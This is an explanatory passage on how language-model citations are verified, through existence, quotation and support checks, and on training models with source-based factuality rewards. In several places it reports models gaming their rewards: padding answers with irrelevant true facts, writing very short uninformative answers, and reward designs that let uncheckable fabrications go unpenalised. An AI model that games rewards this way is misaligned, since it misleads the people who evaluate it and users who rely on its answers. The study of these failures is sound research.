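Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Tolvexin, an invented migraine drug, and gets an answer with three citations. According to the answer, a 2019 trial by Harmon found that Tolvexin halves the number of migraine days, a 2021 national guideline calls it "the preferred first treatment", and the drug is safe for children because a 2022 trial by Ortiz reported "no serious adverse events".

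A search of publication indexes finds no trial by Harmon, so that citation fails the first test. The guideline exists but does not contain the quoted words, so that citation fails the second. Ortiz's trial exists and contains the quoted words, but all the patients were adults, so it does not support a claim about children and the citation fails the third test. If the chatbot then changes "children" to "adults", the citation passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because the journal has retracted the trial for unreliable data.

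An index record may be enough for the first test, but the second needs the full text. The third also needs a person or system to interpret that text. In automated systems this is usually a language model, which has the same weaknesses as other model judges. The cited work may not help with the fourth test, since a retracted trial can read just like a sound one.

### From an answer to a list of claims

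Systems that check long answers tend to follow the same procedure:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each of which makes a single point. "Tolvexin, approved in 2018, halves migraine days" becomes one claim about the approval and another about the effect.
2. The system looks for evidence on each claim, in a fixed collection or on the web.
3. A judge compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or not found.
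4. The system rewrites or removes the claims that failed, or withholds the answer.

For fabricated justification, "not found" is the most important label. Nobody publishes a page denying a trial that never took place, so a search for Harmon's trial will probably find nothing. A system that removed only contradicted claims would leave the fabricated trial in. Removing every claim that the search cannot confirm is safer, but it also removes true claims that the sources don't cover.

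A check has to cover the final version of a text, because the last step can add new errors. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview in Chinese (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in healthcare at Columbia University, described using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He made a point of checking all the references, but the chatbot still added a false one, which the journal's editor noticed.

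The usual summary of the results is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. For an answer y and a chosen source C, *FActScore* (2023) defines it as

f(y) = (number of atomic claims in y that C supports) / (number of atomic claims in y).

If an answer makes eight claims and C supports six, f is 0.75, whether C contradicts the other two or doesn't mention them. A model's score is the average of f over the prompts it answers. Unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised, this measure does not reward a guess over "I don't know", because it excludes abstentions. But it ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can score well by saying very little.

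A model can also score well by padding its answer. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the measure gives every claim equal weight. An answer with four claims, one of them invented, scores 75%. Adding 16 easy true claims raises the score to 95%, even though the answer still contains the invented claim.

Parts of the procedure are older than the measure. *RARR* (2022) took text that a model had already written, researched it with a search engine and revised it. In *CRITIC* (2023), a model drafts an answer, then repeatedly criticises it using outside tools and corrects it, stopping when it finds no fault or after a set number of rounds. This required only examples in the prompt, with no special training. FActScore relied on a chosen knowledge source, while SAFE (2024) used Google searches. More recent studies have measured how often the individual steps go wrong.

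### Whether the cited work exists

The first test looks easy to automate. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free tool that looks up references in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three large indexes of scholarly work. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for computer science teachers, flags a reference immediately if its link is dead, if no record matches its title, or if its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, does not resolve. If the reference passes, the teacher compares its authors, year, venue and page numbers with the index record. The guide also includes a prompt that asks a general-purpose chatbot to carry out the first step and report whether each work exists. A chatbot that cannot search the indexes has no external source to check against, which was also the problem when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

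Whether a DOI works is weak evidence of whether a citation is real. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an evaluation across 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate field in references, so a broken DOI may belong to a real work. Fabricated citations can also have working DOIs. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 citations on mental health and gave DOIs for 33 of the fabricated ones. Of these DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

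*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), a study of 50 survey papers about language models, shows how misleading a lookup can be. Its first version reported that 17.0% of the citations could not be traced. The corrected version, from November, found that 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated. The first version had read citations from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look invented. None of the 939 citations it classified as phantoms matched a fabricated reference. It had also read no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

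For the second version, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and never treated a failed lookup as evidence that a work did not exist. The automated search still flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, only five of which were fabricated. It counted the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles were similar to real ones. Gaps in the indexes also caused problems. Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed by hand, 19 were real works missing from the indexes, and another 79 were items such as blog posts and technical reports.

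Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine details of real publications into one that does not exist. One had the correct preprint number for the paper on Self-Refine, a real method, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the number alone would have seemed to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of author lists flagged only two of the nine, and finding the others required reading the entries. İlter made the final decisions alone with help from a language model, so the count of 13 may be slightly off, but the true rate is clearly far below 17%.

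Naboulsi faced the same problem on a larger scale, with 40,840 citations to check for the study of post-training and fake citations. A program first looked for each one in databases that included PubMed for medicine and CourtListener for court decisions. Naboulsi also labelled a sample of 50 citations by hand without seeing the verdicts, and the lookup agreed with only 46% of these labels. One reason was that it could not distinguish works that did not exist from works missing from its databases. A language model with web search therefore reviewed the 31,980 citations that the lookup had called fabricated or unverifiable. The model's verdict replaced the lookup's unless the model could not decide. With this review added, agreement on the sample rose to 96%.

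The 96% is only eight points better than calling every citation real, because 88% of the sample was real. Naboulsi later labelled 150 citations from the main experiment, chosen to include more fabrications. After weighting, the full procedure was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everything real. When the judge overruled the lookup and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. When it called one fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60. Verdicts were least reliable when the lookup had accepted a citation as real and the judge had not reviewed it. Eight of 20 such citations were fabricated, so Naboulsi had the judge review 6,852 citations of this kind as well.

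The judge needed a rule for citations that partly match a real work. A citation with the wrong year or venue counts as real but has a metadata error. A citation that pairs a real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated, because it describes a work that does not exist. Whether the citation still identifies a real work matters more than how many details are wrong, so a real case name with the wrong printed citation also counts as fabricated. But the judge could not search CourtListener, and an ordinary web search may confirm a case name without confirming the volume and page after it. The false citation of *Zicherman* in the *Varghese* opinion could pass such a check, so Naboulsi may have undercounted legal fabrications.

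The judge also changed during the run, although the mix of citations stayed almost the same. The table divides the run into three stages. Effort is the judge's own report of how much checking it did.

| Stage | Citations | Average effort | No checking | Called fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16,500 | 2.03 | 1.6% | 36.9% |
| Middle | 7,500 | 1.66 | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Late | 7,980 | 2.09 | 1.1% | 49.8% |

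In the middle stage, the judge checked less and called more citations fabricated. On questions about well-known works, the share of citations it accepted as real fell from 66% to 55%. The verdicts did not recover when the checking did, and fabrication verdicts also rose among citations that the judge had made some effort to check. This is evidence against the explanation that the judge assumed a work was fake when it had not found it. Naboulsi could not establish the cause. The drift did not appear to affect some stages of training more than others, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them, though it makes the exact rates less certain.

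The judge left 188 of the 6,852 citations in the later review undecided, and in at least 45 of those cases a website had blocked its access. In practice, the procedure tested only whether cited works existed. Naboulsi had planned a separate label for misgrounded citations, but the judge never used it.

### Whether the quoted words are there

A program can run the second test by searching the source for the quoted string. A long invented quotation has almost no chance of passing, however convincing it sounds. A match on a short phrase is weaker evidence, because a phrase like "no serious adverse events" could appear in reports of thousands of trials.

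Exact matching can also reject genuine quotations because of a line break, a different style of quotation mark or a space lost from a PDF. The program can remove such differences from both texts before comparing them. Accepting approximate matches is riskier, because a small difference can reverse the meaning. "Tolvexin did not reduce monthly migraine days" and the same sentence without "not" are more than 90% identical by character count.

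Khan and colleagues (2024) used exact matching in experiments on debate. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations matched the text. The judge could therefore trust that the marked quotations were genuine, even though each debater was trying to win. The judge still had to work out what the quotations showed, and depended on the opposing debater to point out anything a selective quotation left out.

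A genuine quotation can mislead when it is separated from its context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested for this in two systems that search the web and write reports. They used a judge model to assess whether the full source document supported each of about 300 passages that the systems had copied word for word. By this test, the passage had lost essential context in 3.8% of cases for one system and 6.4% for the other. These rates are low compared with the same systems' error rates when paraphrasing evidence.

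### Whether the source supports the claim

Much of the recent evidence on the third test comes from research agents, models that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models act as research agents, then retrieved the pages the models cited. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. A language model made the last two judgements. The table shows seven of the models.

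| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a real page on the right subject, but fewer than half of its claims matched what the page contained. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% on how well its claims matched the linked pages, well below Opus 4.5.

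More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on two models' tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have more pages to combine. A longer search may still find information that a shorter one would miss, so a model's report could improve overall while its citations get worse.

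Some of these failures may come from how they were measured. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence the citation was never meant to support could count as a failure.

Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, built from real tasks people gave to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The systems and questions differ, and so can the standard for support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, measures "citation precision" with a prompt that accepts a source if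 it supports some key points of the statement. Under that prompt, Ortiz's trial of adults might well be accepted as a source for Tolvexin's safety in children. Figures from different benchmarks are comparable only if the benchmarks use the same standard for support.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the point at which errors enter a report. They studied three open-source systems in which several agents pass text to one another. Typically, one agent searches, another writes notes on the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared each sampled sentence with the material that the agent writing it had received:

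1. A judge model copied out every passage in that material that supported the sentence. A program confirmed that the passages appeared there word for word. If together they did not fully support the sentence, it was a hallucination.
2. The judge set aside any passage that had no source attached. If the rest no longer supported the sentence, the agent had relied on uncited material.
3. The judge checked whether the sentence carried the citations of the passages it needed. If not, the citations were missing or incomplete.

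Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. This fits Onweller and colleagues' suggestion that models confuse facts from different pages. Not all of these mistakes reached the reader. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, and about 31% of those were hallucinations. The rest were citation faults, which can occur even when the system has found good evidence for a claim.

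The researchers then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it passages from the original sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes required no new model and raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points without making the reports worse in other ways.

The judge in this study, GPT-5 mini, can misread evidence. Its verdict matched the human one on 76% of 50 sentences. Choosing among six labels is harder than deciding only whether the evidence supports a claim, and the human annotators also disagreed at first on some sentences. Still, a developer who acts on individual verdicts from such a judge will sometimes remove good claims and keep bad ones.

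### Medical citations

In medicine, the kind of citation error a model makes seems to depend heavily on whether it can search. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search available, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of these errors were outright fabrications, which is about a dozen nonexistent works if the models wrote similar numbers of references.

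By contrast, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 85 of 300 references (28.3%) generated by GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on neurocritical care matched no existing publication. The models and specialties differ, so search may not explain the whole gap.

In the cardiology reviews, 77% of the errors were misattributions, in which a valid PubMed number led to a different article. The work named in the reference might still exist and support the claim, with only its number wrong, so a wrong number does not establish Yesil Science's description of these errors as real papers cited for claims they never made. Under the rules that Naboulsi and İlter used, a wrong number alone might be a metadata error. Comparing the title in the reference with the title in PubMed would catch the error, which a check of whether the number exists would miss.

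Shin and colleagues also tested an automated checker based on Chain-of-Verification, a method that checks a draft by answering separate questions about it. Among 270 references that experts had assessed, the checker found 60 of the 62 problematic ones (96.8% sensitivity) and correctly passed 98.6% of the others (specificity). These results are very good, but many of the errors may have been detectable by comparing two titles. The results do not show how well the checker would judge whether an article supports a medical claim.

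They also do not show how many of its warnings would be right elsewhere. If a share p of references is faulty, and the checker has sensitivity s and specificity t, the share of its warnings that are correct is

sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)).

In the test set, the fabrication rate p was 23%, and about 95% of the warnings were correct. If p were 0.14%, the rate İlter found in published surveys, only about 9% of the warnings would be correct. The same checker could therefore be good enough to filter new chatbot output but still need a person to confirm every warning about published papers. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in an audit of biomedical papers, because the audit covered more than 97 million references. It used several layers of checks, including human review and screening by a language model, and reached 91% accuracy.

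Tools that work from the medical literature can be much better at citing works that exist. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search service. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabrications, but 34 of its 40 citations were general mentions of guidelines, without enough detail to identify a document. Gemini and OpenEvidence would both get a perfect score on a measure that counted only nonexistent works, although a reader could look up only 3 of Gemini's citations in full.

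Systems can also check citations as part of writing. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six medical research systems and gave the best one an additional step that verified and repaired citations. Its citation integrity score rose from 40.0 to 90.9, a large but unsurprising gain, since the step worked directly on what the score measured. An evaluation by a single language model had ranked the same system last, which is another sign that a judge's general impression of a text is a poor substitute for looking up its references.

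### Citations added after the answer

A system can write an answer first and find sources for it afterwards, as RARR did with finished text. This is risky because the search starts from the claim. A query based on "Tolvexin is safe for children" will tend to return pages about Tolvexin, children and safety, and a system that must cite something may attach the closest match. Onweller and colleagues' results show that a source's relevance does not guarantee that it supports the claim, though their agents searched before they wrote.

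If the page supports the claim, a reader can use the citation like any other, but the citation does not show where the claim came from. When a system presents such a page as the basis for its answer, it gives an invented account of how it reached that answer, even though the source is real. This matters most when someone wants to know why a model reached a conclusion, or whether different evidence would have changed it.

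A 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues, cited by Onweller and colleagues, found a trade-off between coverage and correctness in choosing whether models cite as they write or afterwards. Citing afterwards is safer if the system can look for evidence both for and against a claim, then change or delete the claim if nothing supports it. RARR's revision step, for example, could change the text to agree with what the search had found.

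### Whether the source is reliable

The methods described so far mostly do not check the source itself. FActScore assumes that the facts in its knowledge source do not conflict, and Hirsch and colleagues assume that whatever an agent receives is correct. These assumptions are sensible for measuring how faithfully a model uses its material, but a system that answers users' questions cannot rely on them, because its answer can match the source and still be false if the source is wrong.

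Some scientific papers now contain invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on Topaz's audit, in which the rate for 2023 was one in 2,828. According to 林, Topaz's team found that 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted. Even if a paper's results are sound, a search for the title of an invented work it cites may now lead to that paper. A checker that counts any mention as proof that a work exists would then accept the citation.

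Excluding the worst papers may not solve the problem of fabricated references. İlter found 11 of the 13 fabrications in just two papers, which suggests that a careful reader could avoid most of them. Yin, whose audit was far larger, found fabricated references spread across many papers. They were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers, but a checker that treated all work from these groups as unreliable would reject much sound work.

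A page that a language model wrote without consulting any sources adds no more information than a self-check does. Ten such pages that agree with an answer are much like ten samples from the same model, and may repeat the same error. A judge that sees only their text cannot reliably recognise that they were written this way.

A test of reliability therefore needs information about the source, such as who wrote it, when, from what evidence, and whether anyone has withdrawn it. Retractions are the easiest to check, because a program can look up the notices that journals publish. Disagreement between sound sources is harder to handle. If one national guideline recommends a drug and another advises against it, a system that stops at the first guideline it finds will label the recommendation "supported", even though the user needs to know about both guidelines.

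## Training with rewards computed from retrieved sources

A source-based check can also supply the reward in training. In several of the methods below, only the verifier reads the documents, and the trained generator later answers without them. This training can teach the generator to state only what its weights hold reliably, but it can't give the generator the facts it will need for a new question.

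### Two ways to turn evidence into a reward

VeriScore, a measure from 2024, checks an answer's claims one by one against Google search results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned it into a reward. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The first term is close to the share of claims that the evidence supports, and the added 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, with B equal to 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

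The researchers added the relevance term because a model can raise the share of its claims that are supported without becoming more useful. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it responded that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the terms and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

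| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest supported share did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The researchers' main model was the version rewarded for supported share and relevance, but not for detail. They used different models to verify claims in training and in testing, which makes it less likely that the gains come from the quirks of one verifier, but no person checked the claims.

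Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the formula with a single yes-or-no decision, which they call the binary retrieval-augmented reward:

r = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against eight retrieved passages without splitting it into claims. It is instructed to give a 1 even if the answer contains information missing from the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict it. The reward therefore tests only for contradiction, although the paper describes an answer as correct when evidence supports everything in it.

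### One answer under both rewards

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. The documents support 18, contradict one, and do not mention the other. The table shows how each reward changes with the answer. The continuous reward here includes only the first term of the formula, F/(T + 1).

| Answer | Supported share | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 20 claims | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 |
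| 20 trivial true claims added | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Contradicted claim deleted | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Contradicted and unmentioned claims deleted | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | no claims | 0 | 1 |
| 20 invented claims that no document mentions | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |

Under the continuous reward, padding the answer raises the score more than deleting the error does. Deleting both doubtful claims raises it further, unless the padding exceeds 36 trivial claims. The relevance term can remove the advantage of padding. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1, and the 20 trivial claims raise the first term by only 0.07, so padding lowers the total reward if it makes the judge prefer the reference answer.

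Padding doesn't raise the binary reward, which rises to 1 only when the model removes or corrects the contradicted claim. But the reward doesn't penalize the claim that no document mentions. In the last row, an answer made up entirely of obscure invented claims earns as much as an honest abstention. The invented trial by Harmon in the Tolvexin example would also go unpenalized.

The continuous reward treats unmentioned claims as unsupported, so it doesn't have this gap. Its weakness is that "I don't know" scores zero on the first term, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. This creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in right-or-wrong benchmarks.

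### Results of the binary reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, which are biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects, it gives the share of claims that retrieved evidence did not support. PopQA has short factual questions and GPQA graduate-level science ones. On both, the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's replies to general requests with another model's.

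| Measure | Original | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The paper reports these gains as 39.3% fewer hallucinations in long answers, 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. The first figure is a relative reduction, but the other two are percentage-point differences. In relative terms, wrong answers fell by about 62% on PopQA and 43% on GPQA. Qwen3-4B also improved, with unsupported claims falling from 66.2% to 37.7%.

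Most of the improvement on short questions came from abstention. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By these figures, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, the model did as well as before, so it had not forgotten the facts.

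The abstentions are consistent with the reward, under which "I don't know" scores as high as a correct answer. Training also penalised drift from the original model, which answered most questions, so it discouraged abstaining every time. In another run, where this penalty was weak, the model exploited the reward by writing very short answers that contained little information.

The long answers provide some evidence on whether training reduced invented claims that no document mentions. The reward ignored these claims, but the final test counted them as unsupported. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. This number would not have fallen so far if the model had simply replaced contradicted claims with uncheckable ones. But biographies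 suit the method better than citations do, because a false birthplace or employer often conflicts with a published one, while an invented citation seldom conflicts with anything.

The way the researchers gathered evidence could also let fabrications go undetected. Searching the web during training would have been slow, so they saved up to ten pages for each prompt beforehand, using a reference response as the search query. The saved pages are therefore likely to cover the same points as the reference response, and less likely to contradict a fabrication about something else. The researchers also discarded prompts with fewer than three usable pages, which removed the questions on which obscure fabrications would be hardest to catch.

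The yes-or-no reward's advantage over the continuous reward in general ability may owe less to its format than the paper suggests. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their continuous reward as VeriScore alone and mention no relevance term. In the earlier study, adding that term shifted GPT-4o's preference from the original model's answers to the trained model's. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any of the general tests, so results on those tests partly determined which version they reported.

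Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models with both rewards as baselines for their own method and found smaller gains. Their score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the continuous reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. This score gives shorter answers less credit, which could explain part of the difference. Different training questions could also contribute, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Still, the size of the benefit seems to depend a good deal on the model and the measure.

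### The same training with a judge that has no documents

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained both models on scores from a language model judge, which rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10 without access to any documents. Unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 68.1% for Qwen3-4B, while wrong answers to short questions fell slightly. In one of the paper's examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

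Of the training experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether a judge without sources encourages fabrication. The two judges differed in more than access to documents, since the one without documents rated general quality and the one with them looked only for factual conflicts. A judge without documents that looked only for errors might do better. Still, with the same models and training method, rewards from the judge without documents slightly increased unsupported claims, while rewards from the judge with documents greatly reduced them.

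### Penalising claims that nobody can confirm

A reward can discourage obscure fabrications by penalizing unconfirmed claims. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called RLFH, described in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. The model being trained splits its own answer into statements, compares each one with passages from Wikipedia, and labels it correct, vague or wrong, with separate labels for hedged statements. "Vague" means that the passages do not show whether the statement is true. The model also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

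For Qwen2.5-7B, the basic reward was 0.45 for a correct statement, −1.0 for a vague one and −1.7 for a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was −1.8 for a vague statement and −2.2 for a wrong one, so an invention that nobody could check was penalized nearly as heavily as a proven error. Hedging slightly reduced both the reward for a correct statement and the penalty for a wrong one.

Informative statements earn an extra reward, which keeps the model from saying almost nothing. For a sentence with a single statement that the Qwen model rates 4 for informativeness, the extra reward is about 0.83. The total is then 1.28 if the statement is correct, −0.17 if it is vague and −0.87 if it is wrong. An invention that can't be confirmed therefore still gets a slightly negative total. If the statement can only be correct or wrong, making it has a positive expected reward when its chance of being correct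 is above about 40%. Without the extra reward, the threshold would be 79%. Kalai and colleagues derived thresholds of this kind for whole answers, and here they are applied to single statements.

RLFH raised the average share of supported statements across three tests from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model made fewer unverifiable statements. It also became more cautious, responding to 59% of the biography prompts, down from 73%. Its average biography contained fewer wrong facts (15.5, down from 23.1) but also fewer correct ones (17.5, down from 20.9).

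Surprisingly, the model could safely act as its own judge, even though models can be lenient when rating their own code. Wen, Lou and colleagues also tried other judges. For Qwen, the model in training and a fixed copy of the original gave the same average score. For Llama, the model in training did slightly better than any fixed judge. Self-judging may have worked because the judge saw one isolated statement next to a passage, which is closer to reading comprehension than to reviewing one's own work. A larger model did the final evaluation, so a judge that had merely become lenient would not have produced these gains. The researchers still warn that a model could learn to make errors and approve them at the same time. Their training runs lasted at most about three hours on a single machine, so it remains unknown whether this would happen with longer training.

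*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes Ground-GRPO, which gives the generator the documents as well. The model answers from a numbered set of documents and cites them by number, so it has little chance to invent a source, and the main danger is a misgrounded citation. A statement that contains the correct answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if the cited documents support it and loses 0.5 if they do not, so a right answer with a bad citation earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. A separate model, trained to recognise whether one text follows from another, checks the citations.

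In the second stage of training, half of the questions have no answer in the documents. Refusing one of these earns up to 1 point. On a question that the documents do answer, refusing earns nothing and any attempt earns at least 0.5, even a wrong one. Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that the documents contain the answer. A refusal earns about 1 − q on average and a wrong attempt earns 0.5q, so even a wrong attempt scores higher than refusing when q is above two thirds. If the model would answer correctly and cite properly, attempting the question scores higher when q is above 0.4.

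Sim and colleagues scored models on correct answers, justified refusals and sound citations, then averaged the three scores. Training raised this combined score by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for those that do not. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B's refusal score rose from 42.0 to 66.7 and its citation score from 74.7 to 88.0.

Rewarding correct refusals does little for a model that cannot tell when to refuse, and some models got worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on the same set, and its overall score fell from 58.2 to 55.5. Llama 3.1 8B, also without reasoning, answered 1% to 4% of questions before training and all of them afterward, including those with no answer in the documents.

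Besides documents, the method also needs someone to supply the correct answers and identify which questions the documents can answer. This is feasible for a benchmark but much harder for the open questions people bring to a chatbot.

### Using the evidence before training

Searching for evidence on every claim slows training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do all the searching before training. For each question, the untrained base model writes eight answers. A verifier compares their claims with Wikipedia and labels them supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They use the supported claims as a checklist of facts the model can state, and train a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to recognise true statements.

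During reinforcement learning, nothing consults Wikipedia. The main part of the reward is

R = κ(recall) + γ(precision) + μ(truthfulness),

where recall is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, precision is the share of the checklist facts it addresses that it gets right, and truthfulness is the reward model's average score for the answer's claims. The weights κ, γ and μ add up to 1. Computing the rewards takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with nearly 11 for methods that search, even when those run their searches in parallel.

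Qwen2.5-14B's supported share in biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2% when half of the weight was on truthfulness. Putting all of the weight on truthfulness raised it to 69.6%, but the answers lost much of their correct detail. On a harder set of questions, a judge preferred that model's answers to the original model's only 15.3% of the time. With no weight on truthfulness, the model gave more detail and the supported share rose by only two points. An abstention makes no claims, so it gets no reward from any of the three terms. The checklist partly offsets this because it contains only facts the base model has already stated correctly at least once.

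The reward model in this method reads only the answer, but its training labels came from a source. Unlike a model that checks itself, it can therefore add some information about the world that the generator lacks. Obscure fabrications remain a problem because the reward model was trained on supported and refuted claims, while claims with too little information were left out. To score an invented trial, it has to extrapolate from claims that were all easy to check. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that tying a model to what its base version knows could reinforce that version's mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia labels to limit this.

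Luo and colleagues proposed calibration-aware generation, which uses evidence to write training examples and involves no reward. A model reasons through a question, and VeriScore checks the claims in each step against search results. The researchers label each step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and removing or softening the rest. The model learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, and smaller models also learn from a larger trained model.

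When the trained model answers a new question, it labels its own steps without looking anything up. It leaves out the parts it has marked as unreliable instead of refusing the whole question. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 61.5 to 71.8, and Qwen3-8B's from 65.6 to 70.6. Methods that trained Qwen3-8B to refuse whole questions scored only 30.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims and so gets zero on this measure.

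Luo and colleagues also gave the models documents to use when answering. On biographies, their basic training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 49.7, while documents raised the untrained model's score to 84.4, as the information argument would predict. But the advantage of documents depends on the questions. On another test that draws on several kinds of source, training and documents each raised the score by only about two points, to just over 73. Combining training with documents gave the best results on both tests.

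### Learning to judge search results

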